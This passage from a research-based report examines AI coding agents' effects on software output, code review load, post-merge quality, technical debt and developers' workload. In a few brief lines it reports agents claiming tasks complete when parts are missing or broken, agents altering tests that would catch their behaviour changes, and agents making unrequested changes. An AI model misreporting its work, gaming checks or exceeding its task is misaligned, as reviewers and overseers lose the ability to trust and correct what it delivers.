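So the amount of finished work the firms delivered may not have risen at all, or it may have risen by up to about half as much as pull requests did. This result does not rule out a useful effect from agents. The study may be unable to detect a rise of a few percent in finished work, which would still be valuable to a large software company.

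Larger issues are an unlikely explanation. If developers with agents had taken on more ambitious tasks, the same number of resolved issues would represent more work. But Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. Predicted working time doesn't measure how much an issue is worth to customers, though.

They also found signs of a bottleneck in code review, where the model predicts one. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Worse code could also slow reviews, so the bottleneck may come from the quality of agents' work as well as its quantity. Adding reviewers would help in either case, but if the code is worse, better instructions for the agents might help more.

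These estimates come from the August 2026 version of the study. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Chen and Stratton updated the study on November 14 with data up to August 2026, and it now covers 655 firms and 445 million events. Woodruff thinks the new version also supports his earlier argument that developers now produce code faster than they can read it.

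### Whether people use the additional software

To find out whether people use newly released software, Demirer and colleagues counted new software in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store (which offers extensions for Google's browser) and SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs. Where they could, they also measured how much people used each month's new apps in the first three months, using ratings in the App Store and downloads in the two Google stores.

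| Store | New apps per month before | New apps per month in 2026 | Total early use of new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 (April) | Roughly stable |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025, after years of decline) | About 60,000 | Roughly stable |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before |

SourceForge had no such increase in new projects. The timing of the increases in the other stores fits the spread of coding agents, although growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents were common. Extensions are simpler than phone apps, so autocomplete may already have made them easier to produce.

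When more new apps are released but total use stays the same, the average app is used less. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. In the Chrome Web Store, the share of extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

The additional apps may be worse. If an app takes a weekend to build instead of three months, people will publish ideas they would once have dropped, and some will skip the testing and polishing that make an app worth using. Another possibility is that people haven't found the good ones yet. They find apps through search rankings and recommendations, which feature a limited number, and a good app may need more than three months to become known. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. A company could find out for its own new app by testing whether people who find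 it keep using it. If they do, the problem is discovery and better marketing will help, but more marketing would waste money if they leave after a day.

Even if total use stays constant, people could be better off if they switched to apps that suit them better. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because the share of apps without an audience has grown, but the number of new apps that find an audience may have grown too. In their figures, the share of new apps that reach ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, so the number that reach ten still grows if the number of new apps rises by more than half. The number of new apps in the App Store had at least doubled by April 2026. If 14% of them still reached ten ratings, more new apps were finding a small audience than before.

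The app stores are also a poor guide to software that companies write for themselves or for existing customers. The shop doesn't have to attract users to its discount rule, because every customer with a large enough basket gets the discount on the day of release. If such software fails to gain users, it is more likely that the company built something its customers didn't need.

### Revenue and profit

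There is much less evidence on company finances, and none of these studies links coding agents to a software company's revenue. The closest is a survey of 734 executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), which covers AI in general at many kinds of firms. They find what economists call a productivity paradox, in which a technology spreads without a matching rise in measured productivity. They think this is probably because revenue follows with a delay, as it did with earlier technologies such as computers.

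A delay is plausible for software. If the shop builds a better checkout in March, releases it in May and gets a few more orders each week from then on, its spring accounts will show the token bill but hardly any of the benefit. But a delay is also a convenient excuse, because late revenue and revenue that will never arrive look the same in the accounts. Baslandze and colleagues also found that adoption at most firms was shallow and mainly involved subscriptions, so many of these firms had changed too little to expect much higher revenue.

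A company can avoid waiting indefinitely by writing down in advance what it expects to change and by when. The shop might expect the new checkout to reduce the share of customers who abandon their baskets from 60% to 57% within three months of release. If the share doesn't fall, the shop learns that the feature won't pay for itself long before it could see this in its annual accounts.

### Following the work to the customer

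To find out where its own gain gets lost, a company can count the same work at several stages before and after it introduces agents. The figures for the shop might look like this:

| Per quarter | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests opened | 200 | 320 | 60% |
| Pull requests merged | 180 | 261 | 45% |
| Issues resolved on the live system | 60 | 66 | 10% |
| New features that customers still use after three months | 10 | 10 | 0% |

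The biggest loss here is between merging a change and resolving an issue. The shop should first check how long merged changes wait for a release. If they wait for weeks, it needs more testing capacity or more frequent releases. If they don't, it should count how many merged pull requests belong to a recorded issue. Developers may now be using four pull requests for an issue that used to take three, or their agents may be making improvements that nobody asked for.

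The number of releases is often a poor measure of how much software a company releases. A company that automatically releases every merged change has as many releases as merges, and one that releases every Monday has 13 a quarter regardless of how much each contains. The number of resolved issues is a better measure, as long as teams don't split issues to look productive. To check for splitting, someone who doesn't know which issues involved agents can estimate how large the issues are in a random sample from each period.

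The quarter in which a company adopts agents is a poor basis for judging their effect on releases, because changes made before adoption will still be reaching customers and changes made with agents may not have shipped yet. In the GitHub study, coding activity jumped in the first week, but releases rose only gradually over the following months. A company should compare at least two full quarters before the adoption quarter with at least two after it. If it can, it should also keep a few teams without agents during that time, so that it doesn't mistake a busy season for a gain from AI.

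## Reviewing more changes than people can read

Code review also became a bottleneck at the company that doubled its output. A company with more changes than its people can read has to choose which ones they will read, and the choice depends on what it wants from review.

### What review is for

The most obvious purpose of review is to find defects. When Jonas reviews Mira's discount rule, he may notice that it subtracts the voucher first. Review also spreads knowledge, because afterward two people understand the rule. It makes a second person answerable too, since Jonas approved the rule and shares responsibility if customers pay the wrong price. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes this accountability as an obligation that colleagues share. Engineers who work with an AI reviewer still feel responsible for their code, but mainly to their own professional standards.

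AI reviewers can find many of the defects in code changes. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed, but the agents' instructions didn't mention a bug. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, described the bug in one of its five top-ranked comments in 71.9% of cases. A review cost $2.97 and took about ten minutes on average. An agent using a model from five months earlier, February 2026, scored 47.7%, so such figures go out of date quickly. The test counts only known bugs and doesn't show how many of the other comments were useful.

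On 800 pull requests from a large company's private code, the agents' performance fell by up to 25.5%. One reason is that only 23% of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The voucher problem is similar, since a reviewer must know what marketing intended to recognize it.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs. People had caught half of them in review, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half. The estimate assumes that people would still find every bug they found before if they could also see an AI's comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that casts doubt on this assumption. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time.

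AI reviewers do less to spread knowledge. The best evidence is *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of those who reviewed code with AI, 79% used it to understand changes, so it can help a reviewer learn. But 62% of respondents said that reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring, and 19% disagreed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from practitioners' opinions, suggests that the loss is self-reinforcing, because people who review superficially learn less about the code and are then less able to review it well.

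An AI reviewer can't be held accountable. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), developers expected people to remain responsible, and some expected to have to "review the AI review" as well as the code.

### How review changed at one company

At the company that doubled its output, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level between early 2025 and April 2026. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

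He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without commenting stayed at about half.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. He and colleagues don't state which months the 89% covers, so the table assumes it held in early 2025. It shows what happened for every 100 pull requests the company had then.

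| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7x |
| Silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9x |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9x |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 3.1x |

Changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. At least half of the 99 had an automated review. People also reviewed more changes than before, but the median reviewer still commented on only about three a month, and the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may have followed careful reading, but careful reading and a quick click look the same in the records.

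The problem was hard to see in overall speed. He and colleagues measured how long changes took from first commit to merge. The cutoff for the slowest tenth peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. Among changes that received a written human comment, however, the cutoff was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the volume rose. The company had sped up mainly by sending fewer changes through its slowest form of review. Managers can detect this by tracking review time separately for changes with written comments.

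### Why AI-written changes wait longer

After the mandate, changes that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other changes by the same author in the same month. The comparison accounts for the number of lines and files. More rework probably doesn't explain the difference, because the number of review rounds was about the same, although AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments.

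He and colleagues attribute the delay to the review bottleneck. That explains why review slowed in general but not the full 20%, because a shortage of reviewers should delay all of an author's changes that month, whether a person or an AI wrote them. AI-written changes probably also take more effort to understand.

Newman and colleagues' survey supports this, with 49% of respondents saying that authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change and 26% saying this happened less often. If Mira wrote the discount rule herself, Jonas can ask her why it subtracts the voucher first. If an agent chose the order and she didn't notice, he has to work out the reason himself or wait for her to investigate. Authors who run several agents may also take longer to answer. But the company's data can't rule out that AI-written changes are simply harder to review in ways that their size doesn't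 capture.

A partial remedy is to have the agent record its reasons. Osmani's practitioner's guide *Agentic Code Review* (2026) suggests attaching a log of what the agent was trying to do and which alternatives it rejected. Jonas would learn from such a log that the agent had assumed the voucher came first, but not whether marketing wanted that.

### How people review agents' changes in public projects

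*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public GitHub projects had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed another 23%, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

People do not seem to neglect a change because an agent wrote it. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same, at 30% for agents' changes and 31% for people's. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on people's changes. A company that counts human comments as evidence of scrutiny should exclude these instructions.

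Duma and colleagues count a silent approval as no review, so these figures probably understate how many of the changes people looked at. The researchers also didn't account for differences in the size or difficulty of the changes.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations in which a person reviewed agent-written code contained 11.8% more comments than those about human-written code. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked about the purpose of a change or the reasons behind it. These questions were 31% of their comments on people's code but 17% of their comments on agents' code. Reviewers may ask fewer of them about agents' code because they expect nobody to know the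 answer.

Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from human reviewers and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. But AI reviewers made more suggestions, 88,011 compared with 25,673, so each group contributed about 14,500 adopted suggestions. Developers did not adopt about 73,000 suggestions from AI reviewers and 11,000 from human reviewers.

In a sample of rejected suggestions that someone had answered, 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary. Others may never have been read, since about 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment. The low adoption rate therefore depends on whether people read the suggestions as well as on their quality. The data also predate the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

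### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine's output when checking it is tiring. It can lead a human reviewer to trust both the agent's tidy code and the AI reviewer's approval of it.

One error can also cause errors in several later steps. In an example from *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), an agent links a small visual change to the wrong issue, and the developer accepts the link without checking it. Other agents then use that issue to summarize the change and choose a reviewer. As a result, the reviewer has the wrong expertise and receives a convincing description that doesn't match the actual change.

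The conditions for automation bias are common. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of respondents felt more mentally drained by review than before AI-assisted coding, and 53% had less patience and focus for it. Nearly half said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it was less common. These answers don't show whether reviewers miss more defects because they are tired and hurried.

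Eye-tracking studies give mixed results on how much attention reviewers pay to code presented as AI-generated. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed short files with their eye movements tracked. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to an AI tool. Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the pattern of their eye movements did not suggest more thorough reading. By contrast, *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites eye-tracking evidence that AI-generated code gets less attention.

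Despite the first result, working reviewers may still be prone to automation bias. The participants knew that researchers were watching them, and they reviewed only four short files. A reviewer with twenty changes waiting may behave differently. A company can test this by putting a known defect into a few pull requests and counting how often reviewers find it. It should tell reviewers about the tests in advance and make sure that the defects can't reach the live system.

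### Five responses and how each can fail

Policies range from reviewing every change to reviewing none. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes security advice, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, require human review of every pull request. Instructions to agents at StrongDM, a software company, forbid human review. Most companies will want something in between and can combine the options below.

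| Response | How it can fail | Figure that would show the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Nobody checks how the pieces work together | Defects that arise from two or more recent pull requests |
| More reviewers | People approve code they don't know | Silent approvals by people who have never worked on that code |
| AI review first | People check the AI's comments instead of the code | Human comments on lines the AI did not flag |
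| Human review by risk | Dangerous changes end up in the low-risk group | Share of incidents caused by changes rated low-risk |
| Automatic approval of low-risk changes | The system approves changes that a person would have stopped | Serious problems that people find in a random sample of approved changes |

Smaller changes are easier for both people and AI agents to review. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 60% said they now saw overly large changes more often, and 13% said less often. Yang and colleagues found that agents, too, were less likely to find a bug in a larger change, or in one that mixed code with tests and settings. Telling agents to make small changes takes almost no effort. But if an agent delivers the discount rule in four parts, each part may look right even though the discount conflicts with the voucher. One person should therefore review all parts of a feature.

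Of the five, only adding reviewers serves all three purposes of review. But it takes time from other work, and a company that rewards only merged pull requests gives developers a reason to avoid reviewing. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week. Respondents rated support from the organization, including writing down unwritten knowledge so that AI tools can use it, among the most helpful measures.

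In AI-first review, developers correct what an AI reviewer finds before a colleague looks at the change. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, generally preferred to start with an AI-written review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said that it had made the reviews faster. Yet people who used AI for reviews reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

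A company that wants its AI reviewer to find more bugs should change the instructions before paying for more agents. When Yang and colleagues told an agent to explore the code more thoroughly, it found up to 5.8% more bugs at about 10% higher cost. Using several agents improved the result by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

Review by risk directs people's attention to the changes where a mistake would do the most damage. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) argues that current practice distributes effort without regard to risk. Meta scores every change with a model that predicts whether it will cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would still contain 40% of the changes that cause incidents, so people should also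 read a random sample of the changes that the model does not flag.

Meta goes further and approves some changes automatically, with a system called RADAR. An agent's change must pass three checks:

- Fixed rules exclude certain areas, such as code that falls under financial-reporting law.
- The risk model must place the change among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% for some recurring tasks with a good record.
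- An AI reviewer must find only safe kinds of edit, such as deleting unused code or adding log messages, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Recurring tasks also need 60 days without an incident and have a daily limit. After approval, a person can still reject the change during a waiting period.

RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 changes and merged about 332,000 of them. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. This is good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but much weaker evidence that human review would have added nothing, because changes chosen for their low risk should fail less often whoever reviews them. To test whether human review adds anything, Meta could send a random tenth of the eligible changes to human reviewers without telling them that RADAR would have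 approved those changes.

### Deciding what people must read

Who or what wrote a change is a poor guide to how carefully to read it. A person should read a change when a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo, which for the shop includes anything involving payments, customer data or access rights. A person should also read changes that an AI reviewer is likely to misjudge, especially large ones and those that depend on business rules outside the repository. These include bug fixes, because the odds that an agent would find a bug in a bug fix were about half the odds for a new feature.

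Osmani also recommends that people review changes to existing tests, because an agent that alters how the software behaves may also alter the test that would have caught the change in behavior. When only one person understands a piece of important code, the company should have a second person read any change to it, even if the change looks safe.

These rules have to fit the time available for review. Suppose the shop has grown to ten developers who each review for eight hours a week, for a total of 80 hours. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reported 6 to 10 hours. If the shop's developers work like those at the company He and colleagues studied, they open about 100 pull requests a week, averaging 290 changed lines each.

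Khojah and colleagues gave participants up to ten minutes for each file of about 77 lines. At that pace, 290 lines take 38 minutes. With another 15 minutes to understand the purpose, write comments and check corrections, a review takes 53 minutes. Reviewing all 100 changes once would take 88 hours, eight more than the shop has. At the volume of early 2025, about 50 changes of 250 lines each, reviews would have taken 40 hours.

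The shop could divide its week as follows, assuming that all three groups have changes of the same average size.

| Kind of change | Number | Human review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments, customer data and access rights | 15 | Two people read each change | 26.5 |
| Other features and fixes | 45 | One person reads each change | 40 |
| Low-risk changes, such as log messages and unused code | 40 | One person reads a random five | 4.5 |
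| Total | 100 | | 71 |

That leaves nine hours for busy weeks and for sorting through the AI reviewer's comments. Running the AI reviewer on all 100 changes would cost about $300 at the price Yang and colleagues reported.

The plan depends heavily on reading speed, which the shop should measure by timing some of its own reviews. The files in the eye-tracking experiment were short and self-contained, and the researchers didn't measure how many defects participants found. If the shop's code takes twice as long to read, a review takes 90 minutes and the plan needs 120 hours. The shop could save some of that time by splitting up its largest changes. If that isn't enough, it should limit how many pull requests its agents may open, because otherwise it will have to merge ordinary features that nobody has read.

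## Checking quality after the code is merged

A company that merges changes nobody has read will discover some of their defects on the live system, and how soon depends on the defect. If the discount rule crashed the checkout, the shop would revert it within the hour. But if the rule only subtracts the voucher first, some customers pay too much until one complains in the third week and Jonas fixes the rule in a new pull request. Half a year later, a colleague who wants to add a second discount may need two days to understand the first.

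| Signal | When it usually appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reverts | Within days | Defects that nobody notices quickly, or that developers repair instead of undoing |
| Follow-up fixes | Within weeks | Defects that nobody reports, and fixes that nobody links to the original change |
| Incidents, meaning failures that disrupt the service | At any time | Wrong results from a service that keeps running |
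| Complexity and warnings from automatic checks | Over months | Whether the code does what the business wanted |

The last row concerns technical debt, the extra future work that a quick solution leaves behind.

### Reverts and follow-up fixes

At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that after developers started using AI, reverts did not become a larger share of their pull requests. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

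The share of merged changes that are later reverted can fall even as the work gets worse. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a quarter and later reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If agents then add 800 small cleanups, which seldom go wrong, the share can drop below 2% even if more of the other changes are reverted.

| Per quarter | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
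| Reverts of ordinary changes | 20 (2.0%) | 24 (2.4%) |
| Small cleanups | 0 | 800 |
| Reverts of small cleanups | 0 | 4 (0.5%) |
| All changes | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| All reverts | 20 (2.0%) | 28 (1.6%) |

The overall share falls from 2.0% to 1.6%, even though ordinary changes fail a fifth more often and the company has eight more failures. The example's totals grow by the same factors as the real company's. But maintenance work at the real company did not grow faster than other work, so easy changes probably explain less of its flat share than they do in the table.

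Dividing reverts by resolved issues avoids most of this dilution. If the 1,000 changes resolved 300 issues and the 1,800 changes resolved 330, reverts rise from 6.7 to 8.5 per 100 issues.

In its figures, the company also assigns each revert to the person who opened it. If Jonas reverts Mira's change, the revert counts toward his share, not hers.

To look for problems that take longer to appear, He and colleagues checked whether a merged change's author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after other changes. But the same authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which a defect would not prompt. They seem to have been busier in general, and the small remaining difference could easily be chance. The result was similar after two weeks.

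This test would miss the voucher problem because it counts only fixes made by the same author within a week, and Jonas fixes Mira's change in the third week. It also counts many unrelated fixes, because developers there open so many pull requests that about 45% of all changes were followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author. He and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive, and think their evidence rules out a sudden drop in quality but not a gradual one.

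### Incidents

There is less evidence on incidents. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reported in 2026 that 22,000 developers were rewriting far more code and had more incidents per pull request. The rise in incidents per pull request is more serious than it looks, because growth in pull requests should lower that ratio. If the ratio rises by half while pull requests double, the total number of incidents triples.

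But these figures come from a vendor whose product helps monitor the problem. It is also hard to separate the effect of AI in customers' records from that of faster releases, new products or stricter incident reporting. Before relying on the figures, a company should find out whether they compare the same teams over time or different teams with each other. Rewritten code is also not always a sign of poor quality, since a developer who has an agent try three designs will discard a lot of code without harming any customer.

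### Defects that stay in the code

Static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, can find some defects that nobody has reported. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) applied it to 302,579 commits whose records named one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 public projects. They compared the files just before and after each commit to identify the problems it had added, then looked for the same problems in the project's latest version.

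About 9% of the commits added at least one problem. Of all the problems, 89% were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% could make the program fail, and 5% were security risks. AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security risks as they removed.

Some of these defects look harmless in review. In a test script for Intel's librealsense project, GitHub Copilot replaced a plain number with a named constant, which is normally good practice, but never defined the constant. The script failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer fixed it three weeks later.

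Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track were still there in the latest version. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers fix most problems early or not at all, although the older commits may come from different kinds of projects.

The study doesn't compare AI-written code with code that people wrote alone, so it can't show that AI-written code is worse. Code smells in human-written code also tend to remain for a long time. The number of surviving problems had passed 100,000 by February 2026, but it would have grown even if each commit had been getting better, because the number of AI-written commits was rising quickly.

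The problems were concentrated in few commits, and those commits had about 17 problems each on average. If a company's code resembles these projects, running the same checks before merging would therefore stop fewer than a tenth of its AI-written commits. Some of these would be stopped by mistake, since about 14% of the problems in a manually checked sample were not real.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

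Many small problems can together make a project harder to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The researchers dated adoption by the first Cursor settings file in each repository, followed the projects until August 2025 and used difference-in-differences. Their complexity score measures how hard code is to follow and rises, for example, when conditions sit inside other conditions. Hao He is also the first author of the study on the company that doubled its output.

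| Monthly measure | Average change after adoption | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 3% | No |
| Lines added | 29% | Yes |
| Warnings from static analysis | 30% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | 7% | No |
| Complexity | 42% | Yes |

The projects' commits rose by 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, but the researchers could not detect a gain after that. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

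Most of this increase seems to come from having more code. When the researchers accounted more closely for each project's growth, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. A project that adopts Cursor may therefore have no more warnings than one that grew equally fast without it, though its code is somewhat harder to follow.

The researchers estimate that complexity and warnings reduce later output. However, complexity rose by only 42%, and it would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's effect on speed. They think the projects slowed down again partly because many developers lost interest in the tool. Projects still produced more in months when someone was editing the Cursor settings, though those may simply have been busier months.

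The typical project had three contributors, who could stop using Cursor whenever they wanted. A company that mandates AI use, requires tests and pays reviewers may keep more of the speed and catch more of the problems. The tools have also improved since then.

### The cost to the next developer

A complexity score matters to a company only if it predicts extra work. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) measured that work directly in a late 2024 experiment, reported in *Echoes of AI*. First, 76 people, most of them professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application, about half of them with AI. Then 75 others each extended one of these solutions without AI. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 75 people a solution made with AI or one made without it.

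In an experiment by Borg and colleagues, people who built on AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the rest took 173 minutes. This 37-minute difference is very uncertain. The data are consistent with people working on AI-assisted code being anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, and a 38-minute delay would be about a fifth of the working time. Code quality did not clearly differ either. The researchers found no maintenance penalty, but their experiment was too small to rule out one that a company would care about.

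The study also predates the wide use of coding agents. Participants mostly used Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and each solution went through only one further change. Borg works at CodeScene, whose code-quality score was one of the measures.

Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) reach a gloomier conclusion in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, which studies Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool that officially supported only some programming languages. After its launch, 1,660 projects in supported languages received 4.3% more pull requests than expected from the trend in 1,095 other projects. For a given number of pull requests, developers also made 2.4% more corrections before merging.

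The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that maintenance is crowding out experts' own work. But they estimate that each person did only about ten extra reviews a year, which is hardly enough to explain 164 fewer commits. These contributors opened only nine fewer pull requests a year, so part of the drop may come from putting more work into each commit. The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot.

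Xu and colleagues treat corrections before merging as technical debt. These corrections take time, but they also show that reviewers caught the problem before it entered the shared code. If human review at a company has become less thorough, a drop in corrections could be a worse sign than a rise, because reviewers may be missing more problems.

### Why the findings can all be right

Reverts measure how often individual changes fail, while warnings and complexity measure what has accumulated in a project. Suppose the shop has 50,000 lines of code with 500 warnings, and agents help add 15,000 lines of the same quality. Warnings rise by 30%, to 650, but stay at ten per 1,000 lines. The next change is no more likely to need a revert, and a developer who extends one small file notices no difference, but one who has to change how prices work throughout the shop has 30% more code to search.

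Maintenance problems also take time to appear. At the company that doubled its output, the share of pull requests with the AI label rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026. Much of the AI-written code was therefore only a few months old, and the gains came mainly in newer repositories. Developers had so far had few reasons to change that code. The experiment by Borg and colleagues covers an even earlier stage, the first change to the code after it was written.

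The share of changes that get reverted has stayed flat. Problems could still appear later, but the flat share isn't evidence that they will. Complexity scores are meant to measure how hard code is for people to understand. If agents can safely change code that people find confusing, complexity will matter less than it used to, except when a person has to step in.

### Written instructions for agents

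Many teams keep files in the repository that tell agents, for example, which conventions to follow and which checks to run. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether open-source projects with such files fared better after adopting agents. The table covers projects where agents were the first AI tool. Each figure is relative to similar projects without agents.

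| Change after adopting agents | No instructions or settings for AI | At least one such file |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 53% | 27% |
| Warnings | 24% | 14% |
| Duplicated lines | 15% | 14% |
| Commits | 38% | 28% |
| Lines added | 48% | 69% |

Complexity rose half as much in projects with instructions as in projects without them, even though those with instructions added more code. But this difference could be due to chance, since it is only about 1.3 times its standard error if the two estimates are treated as independent. The evidence for a difference in warnings is even weaker.

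The timing casts more doubt on the idea that the files caused the difference. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had added them before the month in which they adopted agents. The rest added them during that month or later. Projects with instructions were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars on GitHub compared with 55, and may have had stricter reviewers or better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

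Writing a few pages of instructions is still worth trying because it takes little effort. The shop could tell its agents to ask whenever a task doesn't specify how two price rules combine. It should also assign someone to keep the file current. In private repositories at 27 companies, 74% of instruction files never changed after a developer added them, so some agents may be following conventions that their teams have dropped.

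### Following changes as they age

A company can learn more from its own records than outside researchers can, if it tracks which change caused each problem. Whoever reverts a change, fixes a bug or investigates an incident should link that work to the pull request that caused the problem, even one merged a year earlier. The company can then compare changes at the same age. If 2% of the changes merged in January needed repair within 90 days and 3% of those merged in July did, quality has probably fallen, unless people have become better at recording the links. Comparing all repairs made by December would be misleading, because the January changes would have had six more months to fail.

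It should make this comparison separately for important code, such as payments, so that hundreds of harmless cleanups can't dilute the result. Other warning signs are repeated repairs to the same file and estimates that keep growing for similar tasks in the same part of the code.

None of these figures measures whether people can still work on the code without help. To find out, the company could pick a few features that agents wrote six months ago and ask a developer who has never seen them to make a small change to each without an agent. If these changes take much longer than similar changes to older code, the company should simplify those features before building on them.

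## What happens to employees' hours, skills and jobs

Developers' ability to change code without an agent depends partly on how they now spend their days. Writing code was a small part of the job even before agents. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 484 Microsoft developers spent 11% of their workweek coding and said that 20% would be ideal. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by February 2026, some engineers at major technology companies said they had stopped writing code altogether.

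### Directing several agents at once

A developer who works through agents spends more time specifying tasks and checking results. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes supervision that begins when developers configure the agent and plan its work, and continues until they have verified the result. Developers wait while the agent works, and some use the time to start more agents. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) runs three to eight at once in a grid of windows. Most developers probably run fewer, as six of the seven METR staff members did.

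The more agents an employee supervises, the less time they have to check each one's work. Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes, then waits until Mira has checked the result and given it another task. With three agents, she can spend ten minutes on each result and keep them all busy, but she never gets a break. To keep eight busy, she has to spend less than three minutes on each result. She could give the agents longer tasks, but then she would have more to check each time.

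Developers who run several agent sessions at once spend some of their time remembering what each agent was doing. *ParallelPilot* (2026) lists switching between tasks, monitoring, and reconstructing interrupted sessions among the burdens of working this way. Fourteen developers who regularly did so already felt this strain.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents reported a reduced workload but also rated at least five supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. In the same survey, 41% said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken, and 37% said that they often had to restart sessions that had become too long or confused.

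AI agents can create extra work for their users' colleagues. At JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that 51% of technical staff who used agents said the agents reduced their mental load, while 31% said they increased it. But 55% of the employees who answered another question said they had to deal with material from coworkers that they suspected an AI had written, which took an average of 1.6 hours a week. A company that asks developers only how many hours their own agent saves them will miss this time.

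### Why easier tasks can make a harder day

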